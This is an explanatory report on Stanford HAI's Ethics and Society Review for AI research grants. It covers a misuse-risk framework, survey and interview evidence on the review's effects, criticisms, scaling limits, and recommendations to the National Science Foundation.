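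### Predicting toxicity

One team planned to build software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Its predictions could help people avoid dangerous substances, but someone looking for such substances could also use the software without changing it. The researchers promised to publicize its intended uses and set up oversight to monitor how people used it.

Telling users what a tool is for won't deter someone who already means harm. Monitoring is more useful, provided that everyone has to run the software through a system the team controls, because the team can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. The panelists encouraged the researchers to develop more extensive safeguards because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users.

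The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Stanford HAI's letter supports this by citing Shankar and Zare's *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (2022). The team voluntarily went back to the ESR for more help, and the ESR began work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. Other applicants had the same difficulty. The panel had few remedies to offer them, and according to Magnus in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), researchers were asking how to limit misuse of their technology "but had no idea of what to do."

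The framework appeared in November 2024, more than two and a half years after Shankar and Zare's article. Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence*, recommend that researchers work through possible responses in order:

1. Look for existing ethical guidelines and regulations that they can adapt to the project.
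2. Try ready-made technical safeguards for AI.
3. Build safeguards designed for this particular system into the model.
4. If serious misuse is still possible and the risks outweigh the benefits, find another way to answer the research question.
5. If the risks remain too great, choose a different question.

They apply these steps to three areas. The first is the discovery of drugs and other chemicals, where a search for treatments could instead produce toxic agents. The second is synthetic data, artificial records that can protect patients' privacy but can also produce fake or misleading results. The third is ambient intelligence, which uses sensors to monitor patients' health without their having to do anything, but which a government could use to spy on them. *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare*, an article from Bioethics Today, later drew on the framework to discuss that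 danger.

The recommended safeguards include restricting access to a model, auditing its data for bias and being open about how it works. Openness can conflict with restricting access, since details that let outsiders check a model may also help someone copy it. Some protection also has to come from people outside the research team. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out research, recommends layered safeguards, including access limited to verified users, review by institutions, and screening by the companies that supply materials. A grant applicant can arrange the access limits but can't control the suppliers' screening.

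The framework's early steps would make the toxicity project's work harder to misuse, but not impossible. Dropping the dangerous version of the research is the only step that doesn't depend on controlling who gets the software, but it also gives up the tool's possible benefits, such as keeping harmful chemicals out of use. The framework leaves researchers to judge when the risks are too great, although they have a strong interest in continuing. In the ESR, the panel can form its own view and report it to HAI. Stanford HAI's letter doesn't say which safeguards the toxicity team finally adopted.

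## Effects on research, objections and growth

The team working on toxic chemicals went back to the ESR voluntarily, but most teams had much less contact with it. In the first year, the panel asked for a reply from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking seed grants. Three of those ten had to reply more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals because it thought each had a suitable plan for its risks. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed grant researchers, then interviewed some of them, to find out whether the process had changed any research.

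### The survey

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects responded. Of these, 58% agreed that the ESR had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to go through the review again (87% to 100%). The intervals come from the journal version of Bernstein and colleagues' paper.

The first range is so wide because 58% is only 15 of 26 people. Five of the 15 chose "somewhat agree," so only ten (38%) agreed more firmly. The 12 projects that didn't answer could also have changed the result. If one researcher from each had said no, the share would have been 15 of 38, or 39%.

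Stanford's publicity also gave a figure of 67% for researchers who had to reply to the panel. This was four people out of six, and an interval calculated in the same way runs from about 22% to 96%. Among the 20 respondents whose proposals needed no reply, 11 (55%) agreed. If one of the four had answered differently, the figure would have been 50%, lower than for the researchers who had less contact with the panel. The Stanford Daily applied the 67% to all 16 teams that had to reply, but Bernstein and colleagues didn't survey the six that were seeking large grants. That gap matters because these were the biggest projects and all six had gone back and forth with the panel.

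Bernstein told Stanford University that he had expected researchers to complain about red tape and was surprised that they were willing to take part again. But 37% of the respondents who hadn't needed to reply to the panel would do so only if required, which shows little goodwill because almost anyone who wants a grant would meet a requirement. The respondents who had replied to the panel all said they would take part again voluntarily, which is better evidence of goodwill, though it comes from very few people.

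Most respondents (73%) also thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. This gives researchers a selfish reason to cooperate, but a project that avoids criticism can still do harm.

### The interviews and the building sensors

Interviewers from outside the ESR's and HAI's faculty spoke to 16 people from 15 projects between December 2020 and February 2021. Four named concrete changes to their research. One had changed the project's main research question, another had changed how the team worked with local experts, and a third had revised its approach to privacy and dual use. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the ESR to influence their work. Five saw no effect on their design, and the last had already finished collecting the data that the panel asked about.

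More often, researchers said that the process had made them think. Eight said it had raised new issues, and six said it had made them think further about issues they already had in mind. A social scientist said that writing the statement had led to a conversation with a co-investigator about ethical problems in AI. An engineer said the team had decided to spend two hours coming up with "bad ways of using this technology," so as not to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Some of the ESR's influence may therefore come before the panel gives any feedback, because applicants know that somebody will read the statement.

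The best-documented case is a project led by Sarah Billington, a Stanford civil engineer. Her team wanted to design buildings that use sensors and machine learning to detect how occupants are doing and adjust the surroundings to help them. The panel worried that employers could use the system to monitor staff or to focus only on productivity. Billington told Stanford HAI that her team hadn't thought thoroughly about how future employers in a building might misuse the system. The team clarified its privacy safeguards, began considering new ways to aggregate and anonymize the data, and expanded its research into how people do and don't want others to use their data. Billington also took up the panel's suggestion that she become an advocate for privacy, and argued for it in her next talk.

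Billington's team took on new research, which goes further than writing a better statement. But Billington also said that the ESR had deepened conversations about privacy that her team was already having, so it is hard to know how much would have happened anyway. One of the anonymous interviewees also described a project on wellbeing in buildings that might put privacy first. The two accounts may concern the same project, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

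The evaluation relies on researchers' reports about themselves, with no record of their earlier attitudes and no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review. Early-stage projects change for many reasons. The interviewers promised confidentiality but told participants that HAI's executive committee would receive a report, so those who might want another grant had some reason to answer favorably. The people who evaluated the ESR also designed and ran it, though they used outside interviewers and withheld the data from a coauthor who supervised some participants as a dean.

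One criticism from Data Ethics Club, a reading group that discussed the paper, was that it measured how participants felt and not whether the process achieved its purpose (Day, 2021, *ESR*). A more direct test would compare what teams promised with what they eventually built, but Stanford's later accounts don't include one. Stanford's ESR web page has only the first-year results, and Stanford HAI's 2024 letter has newer figures for risks but none for changes to research.

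### Objections and replies

One engineer who went through several rounds with the panel said the last one felt "a little bit like busy work." The engineer thought the questions wouldn't change the research and found the exchange much like dealing with the IRB. An earth scientist had a better experience. The panel had asked how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities, and the researcher explained that living close to an ice sheet didn't expose those communities to more sea level change than anyone else. The panelists accepted this and dropped the question. Bernstein and colleagues suggest replacing some written replies with short meetings, which might feel less bureaucratic but would take more of the panel's time.

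Many researchers wanted more structure, such as examples, a training module or specific questions to answer. One medical researcher wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that many of these researchers hadn't read the existing guidance. One interviewee who wanted more guidance pointed out that it also makes it easier to fill in the statement without thinking.

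Some critics think the panel is too harsh, and others think it is too soft. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects in the first year, although the organizers preferred coaching. Even if their comments are helpful, panelists are partly gatekeepers as long as HAI considers their recommendations when it awards seed grants.

Bernstein and colleagues warn that an overly lenient panel could become "ethicswashing," a display of concern that changes nothing. Day's group noted that the panel made little use of its power to reject proposals, and thought the stress-sensor team hadn't really responded to its concerns. A 100% approval rate could result from either leniency or good coaching, so the rate alone can't show which happened.

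The panel will also miss things. Bernstein and colleagues imagine it approving an algorithm for prioritizing patients that later turns out to be racially biased. They suggest that the ESR could then acknowledge the problem and consider how to do better. A medical researcher found this accountability too weak, because an IRB that kept approving harmful experiments would be in serious trouble and the ESR would not, and so doubted that the ESR should have much say over funding. It is also unclear how much the result depends on who reads a proposal. Bernstein and colleagues expect different panelists to have similar levels of concern, but hadn't tested whether those panelists would identify the same kinds of risk.

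The ESR's founders admit that the lack of community members on its panels is a weakness. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends that community representatives sit on ethics review bodies alongside scientists and people who know research ethics. Bernstein and colleagues say the panel should consist of respected faculty from across the campus, which does not address this weakness.

In the survey, 20 of 26 respondents agreed that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and only one disagreed. Opinions in the interviews were more mixed. Eleven interviewees supported this power to some degree, but five of them wanted the panel to use it only after repeated exchanges with an uncooperative team. Some engineers feared that funding would come to depend on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Others argued that a topic with worrying consequences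 is all the more important to study.

If the ESR could block research, it might threaten academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can always look for other funding. That reply was more reassuring in 2021 than it is now. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025) reported that cuts at the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation had stalled research across the country. Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, said the losses made its grants "more important than ever." Researchers with fewer alternatives are less free to refuse HAI's conditions. The threat still seems small while the panel can only advise and almost always supports a project in the end, but it would grow if more funders adopted similar reviews and used them to deny funding.

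Day's group raised the opposite worry, that researchers might choose funders with easier requirements. When other money is easy to find, researchers can avoid the ESR by going elsewhere, so it poses little threat to academic freedom. When money is scarce, the ESR has more influence over research and more power to restrict it.

### More proposals, but not a bigger yearly load

The ESR had worked with 41 proposals after its first year and more than 70 by the time its organizers revised the applicants' template. By November 2024, the total was over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, representing over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI. That is more than the $50 million Stanford HAI said it had distributed by July 2025, so the larger figure may include money that teams requested or could receive in later years.

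These are running totals. About 120 proposals in roughly four years after the pilot averages about 30 a year, fewer than in the first year. The ESR has lasted, but it has not had to handle much larger numbers for HAI, so it's unclear whether it could. Magnus told Stanford University that this was the biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000.

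The arithmetic shows why. Fifteen panelists took part in the first year, and at least two read each proposal:

| Proposals | Readings | Readings per panelist, with 15 panelists |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 82 | 5 or 6 |
| 400 | 800 | 53 |
| 400, if a first sort removes half | 400 | 27 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 533 |

This leaves out meetings and replies. To keep the load at its first-year level, the ESR would need nearly 150 panelists for 400 proposals.

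Bernstein and colleagues proposed the initial sorting step listed in the table. Staff, postdocs or graduate students would read every proposal and pass only the riskier ones to faculty, which might halve the number that faculty have to read. The other applicants could still get written comments and ask to talk to a faculty member. Buljan and colleagues describe a precedent in the EU, where European Research Council staff check proposals with no immediate ethics issues to see whether they need a full screening. However, a quick check could miss risks. In the first year, panelists found new risks even in most of the seed proposals that needed no reply, the ones an initial sort would be most likely to remove.

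Stanford has made more modest changes. It added staff panelists and the list of common risks that interviewees had asked for. It also moved day-to-day administration to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, where the ESR had a program director, a research affiliate and a research associate by late 2024. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for the ESR's expansion, according to CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022), and the National Science Foundation also supported the work.

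### Where the review applies now

According to Stanford HAI's *Grants*, all proposals undergo the ESR before the institute releases funding, but not all of its calls for particular programs mention the review. The 2026 seed grants require an ESR statement. For grants in health and medicine, selected projects would go through the review, according to Stanford University's *2024 RAISE Health Seed Grants*. A new round is open until January 19, 2027, with five grants of up to $100,000 each, but the overview in Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* doesn't mention the ESR. Neither does the 2026 Hoffman-Yee call for letters of intent, although all the large grants in the first year went through the review.

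The clearest exception is a program that HAI runs with the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* offered up to $100,000 for projects on subjects such as monitoring sanctions evasion or illicit nuclear activity. It required an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs and listed a review for merit and fit with the call, but didn't mention the ESR. HAI may have sent the winners to the ESR panel anyway. But the instructions didn't require applicants to explain how they would reduce the risks, the part of the ESR statement that the ESR's founders considered essential.

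### Adoption elsewhere

In 2021, Landay told Stanford HAI that he expected some version of the model to become the norm in AI development. Bernstein and colleagues reported interest from companies and from researchers in elections, bioengineering and sustainability. They argued that having its own ESR would protect a company's reputation and prepare it for future regulation.

*Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation*, from Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, describes the ESR as a model for several major technology companies and says other Stanford schools and programs were exploring it. The hub doesn't name the companies. It lists the European Commission's ethics service among the organizations working with Stanford to learn about the process, but the EU was already reviewing the ethics of research proposals before the ESR existed. *Human participants in AI research* lists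 the ESR alongside Microsoft's program and Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which DeepMind set up in 2019, but both of these also predate the ESR.

Examples of the ESR's use within Stanford are firmer, though small. In 2023, The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had asked the ESR to look at projects outside the formal grant process, and that Waeiss had built a mock review into a course on designing AI.

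### Advice to the National Science Foundation

The ESR's approach would spread much further if a federal funder adopted it. The National Science Foundation already requires applicants to describe their research's "broader impacts," meaning its possible benefits to society. In a November 2024 letter that the ESR's four co-chairs helped write, Stanford HAI recommended that applicants discuss possible harms there as well. The letter responded to the foundation's request for comments on research ethics under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and science funding.

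They also suggested that reviewers consider whether the research could harm society, whether the team has a way to evaluate potential harms, and how well qualified it is to assess and reduce them. To limit the extra work, the foundation could add one or two suitable experts to its existing review panels instead of creating a separate process.

This would be cheaper than copying the ESR, but reviewers would judge possible harm together with scientific merit, rather than afterward as at Stanford. Engineers in the first-year interviews had feared much the same thing. The extra reviewers would also spend time on proposals that never win a grant. Unless the foundation added a stage for replies, they would judge applicants' plans without the back-and-forth that led Billington's team to expand its research on privacy.
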